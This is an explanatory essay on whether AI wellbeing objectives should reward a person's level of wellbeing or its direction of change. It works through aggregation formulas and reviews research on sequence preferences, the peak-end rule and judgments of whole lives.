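# Should AI systems target the level of people's wellbeing or its direction of change?

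## What is the difference between targeting a level of wellbeing and targeting a trajectory?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Most AI systems that deal with the public instead pursue clicks, approving ratings, time spent or revenue. In 2026, several groups of researchers proposed that developers should make people's wellbeing the goal itself. Any such proposal has to settle whether the system should target the level of wellbeing, by trying to keep it high, or its direction of change, by trying to make it rise. The same action often serves both targets, as when a system helps someone out of debt. The targets differ when a person is doing well and will probably go on doing well, or is doing badly but slowly getting better.

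Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sets out. According to hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it is the fulfilment of a person's desires. According to objective list theories, certain things such as knowledge or friendship make a life better, and not merely because the person enjoys or wants them. The choice between level and direction arises under all three, because a person can have much or little of any of these goods and can be gaining or losing them. Direction can also affect wellbeing itself under one version of desire theory, which gives priority to desires about the shape and content of one's life as a whole. Under that version, someone who wants their life to keep improving is better off if it does.

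W_t is a person's level of wellbeing at time t. This notation assumes that people have a level at a time. We ordinarily speak as if they do, as in "she had a bad week", but Bramble (2018), cited in the encyclopedia, argues that only a whole life can be assessed in this way. Change is the difference between two levels, W_t minus W_(t-1), and is positive when wellbeing improves. A trajectory is the whole series of levels over a period, including its direction and shape.

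Two kinds of AI system matter here, recommenders and assistants. A recommender chooses and orders the content a person sees, such as the videos in a feed. An assistant is a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that converses with a person and helps with tasks or advice. The objective of either system is the quantity its developers build or train it to maximize. During training, the system receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

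Much of an assistant's reward comes from people's ratings of single replies. Raters compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer, and developers use those judgments to build a reward model, a second model that scores new replies. A rating is already a crude level target, since it records how pleased someone is with one reply at one moment. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable history for recommenders. Developers tuned early recommenders for clicks, views and likes, and platforms later moved to "long-term value", which mostly meant that people kept coming back.

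### Four aims under one word

A developer who sets out to target trajectories could mean any of at least four things. For weekly scores W_1 to W_T they are:

- the sum of levels over a long horizon, W_1 + W_2 + … + W_T, where the horizon is how far ahead effects count;
- the final level, W_T;
- net change, W_T − W_1, which is also what the weekly changes add up to;
- the sum plus a bonus for a rising shape, for instance (W_1 + … + W_T) + b(W_T − W_1), where b sets how much a point of improvement is worth.

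Other formulas for the bonus would do, such as the slope of a line through the scores. The one above is the simplest.

The table shows how far the aims differ for four imaginary users, who each report a score out of ten every week for a month. The last column uses b = 1.

| User | Weekly scores | Sum | Final level | Net change | Sum plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
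| Rising | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 30 | 9 | +3 | 33 |
| Falling | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 30 | 6 | −3 | 27 |
| Low but rising | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 18 | 6 | +3 | 21 |

The steady user has the highest total. The rising and falling users tie, because the order of the weeks doesn't affect a total. Many people will find that tie wrong, probably partly because they are guessing what happens in week five. If the rising user stays at 9 for another month and the falling user stays at 6, their totals become 66 and 54, and the rising user also passes the steady user, who has 64. So adding up levels over a longer period can achieve some of what people want from a bonus for direction.

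The rising user ranks first by final level, and the falling and low users tie at 6, even though the falling user had twelve more points of wellbeing over the month. A miserable month does not lower the score on this measure if it ends well.

Net change produces the oddest ranking. The rising user and the low user tie for first, so the low user ranks above the steady user despite never reaching the steady user's score of 8. The low user ranks high because they improved, not because they were badly off. A fifth user stuck at 3 all month would score zero, the same as the steady user.

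With the bonus, the ranking depends on b. At zero the formula is just the sum. The rising user ranks above the steady one once b exceeds two thirds, and the low user ranks above the falling one once b exceeds 2. The low user ranks above the steady one only when b exceeds about 4.7, and at that point one point of improvement counts for more than a full month at one point higher. A small bonus therefore mostly breaks ties, while a very large one makes the objective close to net change. The shape-of-a-life hypothesis holds that the order of good and bad times affects how good a life is and that upward slopes are better. Philosophers who argue over it are in effect arguing over whether b should be above zero.

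The table compares different people, but a system giving advice more often has to choose between possible futures for one person. If that person's starting score is fixed, ranking the futures by final level gives the same order as ranking them by net change, because the two measures differ only by a constant. The rankings can differ when a developer compares users who started at different levels, or when the system can influence the starting score.

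### Improvement over what?

Net change is measured against a baseline, and writers who agree on wanting "improvement" do not always use the same one. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a measure called Return on Flourishing. They use "flourishing" as a broader term for wellbeing that includes communities and the natural environment. The formula is (F_(t+1) − F_t) / C_t, the change in flourishing from one period to the next divided by the resources spent, so the baseline is the earlier level. Their abstract, however, describes the measure as the counterfactual contribution of an AI system or policy, which makes the baseline what would have happened without it.

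The change from a user's earlier level and the change relative to what would have happened without the assistant can differ even in sign. Suppose the falling user drops from 9 to 6 with the assistant's help and would have dropped to 4 without it. The change is −3 against the earlier level and +2 against the counterfactual. A developer should want the second number, but it is much harder to get because nobody observes how the month would have gone without the assistant.

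*Optimising for Flourishing* also mixes two of the four aims. It measures success by a change, but the objective it proposes for AI systems is αΠ + βF, where Π stands for profit, engagement or output, α and β are weights, and F is the level of flourishing. If both measures were applied to a single person, the steady user would add 8 to the objective every week and nothing to the return. Ruan and colleagues warn against treating the return as a ready-made reward function, so perhaps they intend one number for judging investments and another for steering systems. A reader who remembered only that AI should "increase flourishing" could build a system that targets either the level or the change.

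*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a third baseline, which is the other replies the model could have given to the same message. Its training method samples several replies, has a simulated user (a language model that plays a person) react to each, and scores the reaction +1 for positive emotion, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. It then normalises the scores across the samples, so that a reply is rewarded for doing better than its alternatives. The paper contrasts this with rewarding absolute emotional outcomes, but this kind of improvement does not measure how the user's emotions change over time. If a cheerful user would turn neutral after one reply and negative after all the others, the first reply still gets a positive reward.

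Researchers have also rewarded change in the ordinary before-and-after sense. In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in practice conversations of up to eight turns with a simulated user. One part of the reward was net change, calculated as the user's predicted emotional score at the end minus the score at the start. Other parts scored the factual reliability of the replies, the quality of the model's reasoning and the plausibility of its predictions about the user. A penalty discouraged needless deliberation.

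Zhang and colleagues describe the emotional part as a trajectory-level reward, a term that can mislead. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, a trajectory is the complete record of one run, which here means the contexts, reasoning and replies of a whole conversation. A trajectory-level reward is any reward computed over that record, including a sum of levels, so it need not measure the direction of change.

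### A longer horizon is a separate choice

Many of the people who call for "trajectory" objectives want systems to count later effects, which has little to do with the direction of change. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that "the target should be the trajectory, not the next response", but mostly mean delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward goals. Denton and colleagues ask for "long-horizon alignment" because replies that satisfy people now may weaken their skills, relationships or sense of agency over months and years. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should actively support flourishing as well as prevent harm, uses the word in a diagram of the AI system's own behaviour. The good regions of that diagram are stable patterns that the behaviour settles into, which is closer to maintaining a level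 than to continually improving.

A level target can cover any length of time. Suppose a user has quarrelled with a friend, and an assistant can either soothe the user or suggest an awkward phone call. Soothing leads to weekly wellbeing scores of 8, 5, 5, 5, and the call leads to 5, 7, 8, 8. An objective that counts only the first week favours soothing, while one that adds up all four weeks favours the call, by 28 to 23. The second objective selects the rising path but gives no weight to the rise itself, since the reverse order, 8, 8, 7, 5, also totals 28. An objective concerned with direction would rank one of those orders above the other even if nothing afterwards differed.

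Training methods often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below one for each step of delay, and the theoretical part of *EmoLLM* uses a sum of this form. With a factor of 0.9 per week, the falling user's month totals 26.2 and the rising user's 25.3. A system with an ordinary discounted objective would slightly favor decline when the undiscounted totals are equal, because the good weeks come sooner.

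The horizon and the quantity can therefore vary independently. *EmoLLM* targets net change over a single conversation, and its model predicts the user's reactions only one to three steps ahead. A developer could equally add up a person's levels over ten years. Denton and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that short-horizon training harms people. That evidence is a reason to lengthen the horizon, but it does not by itself favour change over level.

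### Why the choice matters now

The choice matters more when people ask assistants for personal guidance than when they use them to summarise documents or fix code. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and CTV News reported that OpenAI alone announced in 2026 that it had passed one billion active users. A noticeable share of this use is personal. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, randomly sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of them, or 6%, people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job, how to approach someone they liked, or whether to move halfway across the world. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12%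 and personal finance 11%.

People also report following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, according to a finding by Luettgau and colleagues cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models. But the same paper cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

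The aim a developer picks decides which users count as successes. A company that graded its assistant by net change would score contented users as zeros, however well the assistant served them. Its best results would be among people who arrived in a bad week and recovered, some of whom would have recovered anyway. If it graded by level, its best results would be among people who were already doing well before the conversation. At present, a company couldn't measure either properly from transcripts alone. Anthropic notes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead, and it suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance. One such interview could measure a person's level of wellbeing, but measuring change would also require a measurement from before the conversation.

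## Do people prefer sequences of events that improve?

A developer who wants to reward improvement for its own sake could cite people's own choices. In the early 1990s, several researchers asked people to choose between sequences of the same events in different orders, and majorities often picked the order that got better. This was surprising because economists usually assume that people discount the future, which should lead them to put the best event first and the worst last.

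In *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) asked people to compare jobs that differed only in their pay schedules. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), summarizing the study in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, report that 83% of the participants preferred a salary that rose gradually from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000.

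The falling salary is worth more because money can earn interest. Suppose both salaries change by $1,000 a year for five years. A worker on the falling salary can save $4,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second, then withdraw $2,000 in the fourth year and $4,000 in the fifth. Their spending then matches the rising salary, and at 5% interest they have over $1,000 left. *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) reports that explaining this argument did little to change people's preferences.

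Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) found a similar pattern with dinners in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between a free meal at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, and 86% preferred the French. When these students were offered only the French dinner, 80% chose to have it in one month rather than two. When they were offered both dinners, one in one month and the other in two, 57% put the Greek dinner first.

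The students' answers shifted in the same way when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. This shift is harder to explain. Most people eat at home on most nights, so the options were practically the same as in the single-dinner question, and only the description had changed.

The preference for improvement also depends on how far apart the events are. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago science museum to plan two weekend trips, one to see an irritating aunt who cooks badly and the other to see former colleagues they liked. When the trips fell on this weekend and the next, 90% put the aunt first. When the second trip came 26 weeks after the first, 52% did. When the trips were 26 and 27 weeks away, 83% did. Dread alone can't explain these results, because it should have led more people to put the aunt first when putting her last meant dreading her for half a year. Loewenstein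 and Prelec propose that people want improvement mainly within events that they see as one sequence, and that two weekends half a year apart barely form one. If they are right, a preference about consecutive weekends may not carry over to a trajectory that lasts years.

### A formula for improvement and even spreading

Loewenstein and Prelec proposed a formula to describe such choices. It starts from the utility of each period, u_1 to u_n, where utility is a number for how good the period is to the person:

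Value = Σu_t + βΣd_t + σΣ|d_t|

The first term is the ordinary sum over all periods. The other two compare the sequence with a flat one that has the same total:

d_t = (t/n)(u_1 + … + u_n) − (u_1 + … + u_t)

Here d_t is the utility that the flat sequence would have delivered by the end of period t, minus the utility that the actual sequence has delivered by then. It is positive when the person has had less than an even share so far, so better periods are still to come. The sum of the d_t measures improvement, and the sum of their absolute values measures unevenness. A person who likes improvement has a positive β (unrelated to the β in Ruan and colleagues' objective), and a person who likes to spread good things out has a negative σ.

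Three weeks that score 6, 7 and 8 have running totals of 6, 13 and 21, whereas a flat sequence with the same total would have 7, 14 and 21. The differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the rising sequence is worth 21 + 2β + 2σ. The reverse order, 8, 7, 6, is worth 21 − 2β + 2σ, and three weeks at 7 are worth 21. Anyone with a positive β therefore prefers the rising weeks to the falling ones, but prefers them to the flat ones only if their liking for improvement outweighs their liking for evenness.

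With three periods, the improvement score equals the last level minus the first, so β corresponds to the bonus weight b in the previous section. In longer sequences, the score also depends on the middle periods. For example, four weeks at levels 6, 6, 9, 9 have an improvement score of 6, while four weeks at 6, 9, 6, 9 have a score of 3, although the net change is 3 in both.

The formula includes the evenness term because of another dinner problem, which Loewenstein had given to 37 Yale undergraduates. They chose between two plans for three weekends, then between the same two plans with a lobster dinner added on the third weekend. The table shows the formula's results when dinner at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2.

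| Plan | Improvement | Unevenness | Value | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | −1 | 1 | 1 − β + σ | 16% |
| Home, French, home | 0 | 0.67 | 1 + 0.67σ | 84% |
| French, home, lobster | 1 | 1 | 3 + β + σ | 54% |
| Home, French, lobster | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2β + 2σ | 46% |

No sum of separate scores for each weekend, even a weighted one, can produce this switch, because the third weekend is identical within each pair and so should not affect the choice. The formula allows the switch when σ is negative and larger in size than β. Once the lobster guarantees a good ending, the student can have a French dinner early and avoid two dull weekends in a row.

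Loewenstein and Prelec then asked 52 museum visitors to rate 30 orderings of the same five weekends (one very enjoyable, two moderately enjoyable and two boring). The fitted β was positive for 77% of the visitors, and the fitted σ was negative for 67%. The formula's predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.38 for a discounting formula that could give more weight to either earlier or later periods, and 0.08 for one that could only give more weight to earlier periods.

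The visitors preferred a mixed sequence with a good ending to a steady climb. With 0 for a boring weekend, 1 for a moderate one and 2 for the best, they rated the mixed sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 at an average of 7.3 out of 10, the climb 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 at 6.1, and the steady decline 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 at 3.3. They seem to have wanted a good ending and something pleasant along the way, and they strongly disliked getting all the good weekends first.

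A developer can't use these ratings to decide how large b should be, because all 30 orderings contained the same weekends and nobody had to give up any enjoyment to get a rising order. Frederick and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Hsee (1999) that did include such a trade. People compared four dinners rising in value from $20 to $50 with four falling from $50 to $20 that were worth $10 more in total. Although 68% predicted that the rising dinners would be the better experience, 51% chose the falling ones. An extra 7% in value was enough to split their choices about evenly.

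### What happens when researchers ask differently

Frederick and Loewenstein suspected that much of the preference for improving sequences came from how it had been measured. In nearly all the earlier studies, people had rated or chosen between ready-made sequences that differed mainly in whether they went up or down. So they asked 100 people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh to build their own sequences by spreading 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Respondents made flat sequences 47% of the time, declining ones 27% and improving ones 26%. In a second study, 90 MIT undergraduates spread 20 headaches, massages and sushi dinners over five years, and 50% of their sequences were flat, 25% declining and 25% improving.

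People scheduled good and bad events differently, which the averages don't show. In the student study, 56% of the headache sequences were improving, meaning that the headaches came early, but only 8% of the sushi sequences were. How a person scheduled massages also barely correlated with how they scheduled headaches (0.03 and 0.05 in the two studies). A general preference for improvement should have shown up in both. Still, the flat sequences may not reflect much thought, since Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that many respondents simply divided the total by the number of years.

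They also asked people to price sequences. In one task, 181 Princeton undergraduates considered a year-long medical study that paid $2,000 at the start and $1,000 at the end. The students had to say what final payment would make a rival study that paid $1,000 at the start equally attractive. Anyone who valued a rising sequence for itself should have accepted less than $2,000. Only four students did, and the average answer was $2,711. But this is weak evidence about improvement in wellbeing, because a student who thought about interest would want more than $2,000 whatever they felt about rising sequences.

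The tasks with unpleasant experiences are more informative. Frederick and Loewenstein described an experiment with an electric shock and blood sample on one day, a hand in ice water on another and a dull counting task on a third. When people chose the order, 73% wanted the worst day first. Yet people who named the payment they would need did not ask for less when the worst day came first. In another task, people at a Boston fireworks display considered eating three fluid ounces of ketchup for money. Among those who chose a date, 81% preferred to eat it that day rather than the next day or in three months. In a different group, who priced all three dates, only 14% asked for less money to eat it that day.

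Frederick and Loewenstein explain the conflicting answers with nine motives, three for each shape of sequence.

| Shape it favours | Motive | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | Anticipation and dread | Looking forward to a good event is pleasant, and waiting for a bad one is unpleasant |
| Improving | Contrast effects | People expect an event to feel better when it follows a worse one |
| Improving | Extrapolation | People assume that the trend will continue after the sequence ends |
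| Declining | Uncertainty | A later event might never happen |
| Declining | Opportunity cost | A person can invest money that arrives early |
| Declining | Pure time preference | People care less about enjoyment because it is further off |
| Flat | Diminishing marginal utility | A fifth massage in one year adds less than the first |
| Flat | Equity among selves | People want to treat their present and future selves equally |
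| Flat | Divide-equally heuristic | Splitting things evenly is an easy rule |

On this account, the motives that come to mind depend on how the question is asked. People choosing between a rising line and a falling one think of the first three motives. Asking them to name a price makes them think about interest and delay, and asking them to divide up a fixed number of massages makes them think of equal shares.

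### Later tests with money and lives

The salary result depends on the kind of money involved. In *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016) review two experiments with financial incentives, in which students compared sequences of small payments such as $32 then $16, $24 twice, and $16 then $32. In the experiment by Manzini, Mariotti and Mittone (2010), 80% preferred the falling payments to the rising ones, and 66% preferred them to the flat ones. In the experiment by Gigliotti and Sopher (1997), the figures were 62% and 40%.

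Scholten and colleagues aren't sure which difference in method reversed the salary result. Loewenstein and Sicherman described larger sums, explained where the money came from and showed museum visitors column charts. The two later teams gave students tables of small payments without explaining the source of the money. Scholten and colleagues also cite studies which found that financially sophisticated people are less drawn to rising payments.

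The source of the money seems to matter. *How does the preference for increasing payments depend on the size* (Duffy, Smith and Woods, 2015) analysed answers from 384 students who chose among six income streams with the same total, from option 1, which was flat, to option 6, which rose most steeply. Some students read that the money was wages, and the rest read that it came from a relative's lottery win. When the flat option paid $57,000 a year, the average choice was 3.2 for wages and 2.5 for lottery money. No option fell over time, so every choice except the flat one counted as a preference for rising income, and students who picked at random would have averaged 3.5. The study is therefore better evidence that people treat wages differently from windfalls than that they like rising income in general.

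Even if the findings about money all agreed, they would not settle whether people prefer wellbeing that improves, because people can save money for later but cannot save happiness. This difference equally weakens the falling-money results as an objection to trajectory targets and the rising-salary result as support for them.

Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, asked 101 undergraduates to rate ways of distributing lives saved or lost over three years. In one scenario, a policy could save 24 people in the first year, 24 in the third, or eight in each year. Across eight scenarios, 55% to 62% of the students rated the even distribution best, and 17% to 24% rated the improving one best. Unlike the dinner and salary experiments, this study involved the lives of different people, so the students may have been thinking about fairness between them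 rather than the best order of events within one life.

### Is a rising sequence better for the person who chooses it?

All these experiments held either the events or the money constant, but not the levels of wellbeing, which also depend on savouring and dread. Suppose a weekend with the aunt is worth 3 and one with friends is worth 8. Looking forward to the friends adds 1 to the weekend before, and dreading the aunt subtracts 1. Seeing the aunt first then gives levels of 4 and 8, a total of 12, while seeing the friends first gives 7 and 3, a total of 10. A system that only added up levels would already recommend seeing the aunt first. If it also gave a bonus for the rise, it would count the pleasure of anticipation twice.

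Extrapolation also concerns levels, those that people expect after the sequence ends. Frederick and Loewenstein note that respondents may read 2, 3, 4 as the beginning of 2, 3, 4, 5, even when the instructions rule this out. Someone who suspects that a falling salary will affect their later pay has a good reason to avoid it. Loewenstein and Prelec point out that rising pay can also help people who find it hard to save, because the employer in effect holds money back for them. In both cases the worker wants the rising salary for its effects, and the rise need not be valuable in itself.

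These explanations do not cover everything. Savouring can't explain why only 20% of students delayed the French dinner when it was offered alone but 57% did when it was paired with a Greek dinner, since they could savour it in either case. Few students can have expected two free dinners to be the start of a trend. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people judge each event against the ones before it and weigh losses more heavily than gains. This would lead people to prefer rising sequences, and if it also describes how they feel during the events, those who choose such sequences really do benefit from them.

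But people may be wrong about how events will feel. Frederick and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Novemsky and Ratner (2003) in which people who ate two jellybeans in a row expected the first to affect their enjoyment of the second, but it did not. In another experiment, people enjoyed an average song no more after a worse song than after a better one. Frederick and Loewenstein doubt that anyone eating foie gras at a French restaurant compares it with a dinner at home a month earlier. Jellybeans and songs are minor pleasures, and the contrast between two years of someone's life could well have a stronger effect. Still, these results make it risky to infer that people will feel better because of what they choose.

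A desire theorist might reply that improvement benefits anyone who wants it, whether or not they notice any contrast. But that argument requires a stable desire about the shape of one's life. Most of these experiments concerned meals, weekends and minor discomforts, and even those preferences changed with how the question was asked. An assistant that asked users to choose between two charts of the coming year would probably conclude that they wanted improvement, but it might conclude that they wanted an even year if it asked them to plan the year themselves.

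## Do people judge an experience by its peak and its end?

The people who ranked dinners and weekends were judging events that had not happened yet. Software companies more often ask people to rate an experience afterwards, such as at the end of a conversation or a video. If people gave higher ratings to experiences that improved than to equally good ones that got worse, that would be further evidence that they care about direction. Psychologists have studied how people rate past experiences since the early 1990s. The best-known account of their results is the peak-end rule, which holds that people's overall rating of an experience depends on its most intense moment and its last one.

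The rule depends on a distinction between felt wellbeing, which is what a person would report moment by moment during an experience, and remembered wellbeing, which is how they later judge the whole experience. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) point out in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* that people can make mistakes both in recalling the experience and in turning their memories into one judgment. Felt wellbeing is a series of levels, W_1 to W_T, from which a researcher can calculate a total or a change. The researcher can't recover that series from remembered wellbeing, which is a single number.

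### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Varey and Kahneman (1992). People read lists of discomfort scores that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as hearing loud drilling. They judged the list 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer list adds five more minutes of discomfort. The peak-end rule predicts this because the worst and last scores average 6 in the longer list and 8 in the shorter one. Across all the lists, the worst and last scores accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgments, and the length of the episode accounted for only 3% more.

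Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people would make the same judgment about their own pain by having 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial used the other hand and began the same way, but lasted another 30 seconds, during which the water warmed to about 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant. On a scale from 0 to 14, the students' average discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 points during the rest of the long trial.

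The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. This preference came almost entirely from the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 of whom chose the long trial. The other 11 split six to five in favour of the short one. In a second experiment without the moment-by-moment scores, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

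Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake. They doubt any of the students would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if someone had offered a dry towel. On average, the students correctly judged which trial was longer, but that judgment had little to do with their choice. Most of them said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

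The experiment can't show whether the students liked the milder ending or the improvement that led to it, because the long trial had both. Kahneman and colleagues allow that the improvement may have mattered, citing work by Hsee and Abelson (1991) in which the speed of an improving or worsening trend affected people's evaluations.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, later tested the idea by randomly assigning 682 outpatients to a normal colonoscopy or one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients did not know which version they were having. Those with the gentler ending reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9 out of 10). They also ranked the procedure as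 slightly less bad in a list of eight unpleasant experiences that included a visit to the dentist and two days in bed with flu.

The gentler ending added only about a minute to the procedure on average, and average pain was slightly lower in that group (3.5 against 3.7, a difference that could be due to chance), so total pain was probably about the same in both groups. The trial is good evidence that endings affect memory outside the laboratory, but unlike the cold-water experiment, it does not show people preferring more pain to less.

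Redelmeier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a better memory would bring patients back for later screening. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. But more patients in the comparison group happened to have had a colonoscopy before (47% against 41%), and such patients were more likely to return anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors found, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the gentler ending (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%), so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The gain came from patients with few other reasons to return, of whom 43% returned after the gentler ending and 32% after the normal one.

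These results make it hard to say which kind of wellbeing a doctor, or an AI system, should try to improve. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just for a nicer memory. Yet patients who had been through both versions would mostly choose the longer one again, and we usually trust people's choices more when they have experienced both options. One defence of the gentler ending is that a patient who returns for screening may avoid dying of cancer. Another, noted by Redelmeier and colleagues, is that a bad memory is itself unpleasant. Both defences count later effects on the patient's life, so a developer who added up felt wellbeing over a long enough period could accept them too.

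### Good endings and upward slopes

Someone who cares only about how an experience ends can appear to like improvement. For example, weekly wellbeing scores of 6, 7 and 8 have the same peak as scores of 8, 7 and 6, but they end at 8 instead of 6. People who follow the peak-end rule would therefore prefer the rising sequence, even if they didn't care about improvement itself.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, compared the two explanations in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later rating of it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.66. This is a large effect for psychology, equivalent to about a third of the variation in the ratings. They also calculated how well other features of the experience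 predicted the same kind of rating:

| Feature of the experience | Compared with peak and end |
|---|---|
| Average of all moments | About as strong |
| Trend (whether it got better or worse) | Weaker |
| Variability | Weaker |
| First moment | Weaker |
| Least intense moment | Weaker |
| Duration | Weaker, and close to zero |

The second row matters most for trajectory targets, because the trend predicts people's ratings less well than the last moment does. If people responded to direction itself, the trend should predict them at least as well. The result suggests that many apparent preferences for improvement are really preferences for a good ending. The first row also counts against direction, because a plain average ignores order and still predicts ratings about as well as the peak and end do.

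The sequences 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, 4, 6, 8 have the same peak and the same end, so the peak-end rule scores them equally. The first rises by 6 points and the second has no net change, so a person who cared about direction would prefer the first. The second has the higher average, 6.5 against 5. Going by the meta-analysis, most people would probably rate the second at least as highly as the first.

Still, a weaker effect is an effect, and the three best predictors (the average, the peak and the end) overlap. An experience with a high average usually has a high peak and a good end, so a strong correlation with one may partly reflect the effect of another. For example, the colonoscopy patients' ratings correlated at 0.44 with their worst pain and 0.33 with their pain in the last three minutes, but at 0.56 with their average pain.

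Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, separated these influences in everyday life. They asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland how happy they felt, four or five times a day for four weeks, and collected 131,575 answers. Afterwards, everyone rated how happy they were in general. Some also rated the past four weeks, and others estimated the average of their earlier answers. The table gives the weight of each predictor when all three are in the same model. A weight of 0.5 means the later rating rises by half a standard deviation when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay fixed.

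| Question asked afterwards | Average | Happiest moment | Last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Happy over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Own average answer | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average had by far the largest weight in every row. The happiest and last moments also contributed when people described themselves in general, but when people estimated their own average, Scharbert and colleagues could not distinguish the contribution of these moments from chance. Endings mattered more when the researchers used whole weeks instead of single moments, and the last week had a weight of 0.20 in ratings of the past four weeks.

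Scharbert and colleagues also calculated the slope of each person's happiness over the month. Adding it to the happiest and last moments did not significantly improve the predictions. This is the most direct test of direction in everyday wellbeing among these studies, but it is a fairly weak one. Few people's happiness can have risen or fallen steadily over four ordinary weeks, so there may have been little change to notice. Someone recovering from depression over a year might well remember the recovery itself.

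### Whole lives

Endings also affect how people judge an entire life. In three studies, published as *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to rate descriptions of lives. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly higher than one that continued with some mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had extra years that were only moderately bad. The researchers called the first result the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young, and the second the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect.

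Adding five years at level 6 to a life of 30 years at level 9 raises its total wellbeing from 270 to 300, but lowers its average from 9 to about 8.6 and its final level from 9 to 6. The extra years are a gain under an objective that adds up levels, but a loss to people who rate lives by their average or their ending.

Diener and colleagues tried to separate these two ways of rating by putting the moderate years in the middle of the life. This kept the average the same as when those years came last, but their effect on the ratings was smaller. Raters may have given special weight to the ending, but a dislike of decline would explain the result equally well, because moving the moderate years to the middle also removes the final drop. The James Dean effect is therefore easier to reconcile with the idea that people judge a life by its direction than the meta-analysis is.

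The raters were judging strangers' lives from short descriptions, though, and had no memories of living them. Their ratings also make poor advice. Taken literally, they imply that a very happy person would be better off dying before a merely pleasant old age, and hardly anyone would accept that about their own life or a friend's. Whether a milder version is defensible doesn't depend on how people fill in rating scales.

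### Where the rule fails

The rule works less well for small pleasures. In an experiment by Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008), trick-or-treating children were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tested the same idea in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, people who got a Mars bar and then a lollipop were no less satisfied (5.76 out of 7) than those who got only the Mars bar (5.72). Average satisfaction was 5.59 when the lollipop came first and 4.53 for the lollipop alone.

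The order of the gifts made no reliable difference. Adding the lollipop to the Mars bar neither lowered people's satisfaction, as the peak-end rule and a plain average would both predict, nor raised it. Participants rated the gifts straight away, without eating them, so they had little to remember. Rating one short reply from an assistant may be more like this than like rating a colonoscopy.

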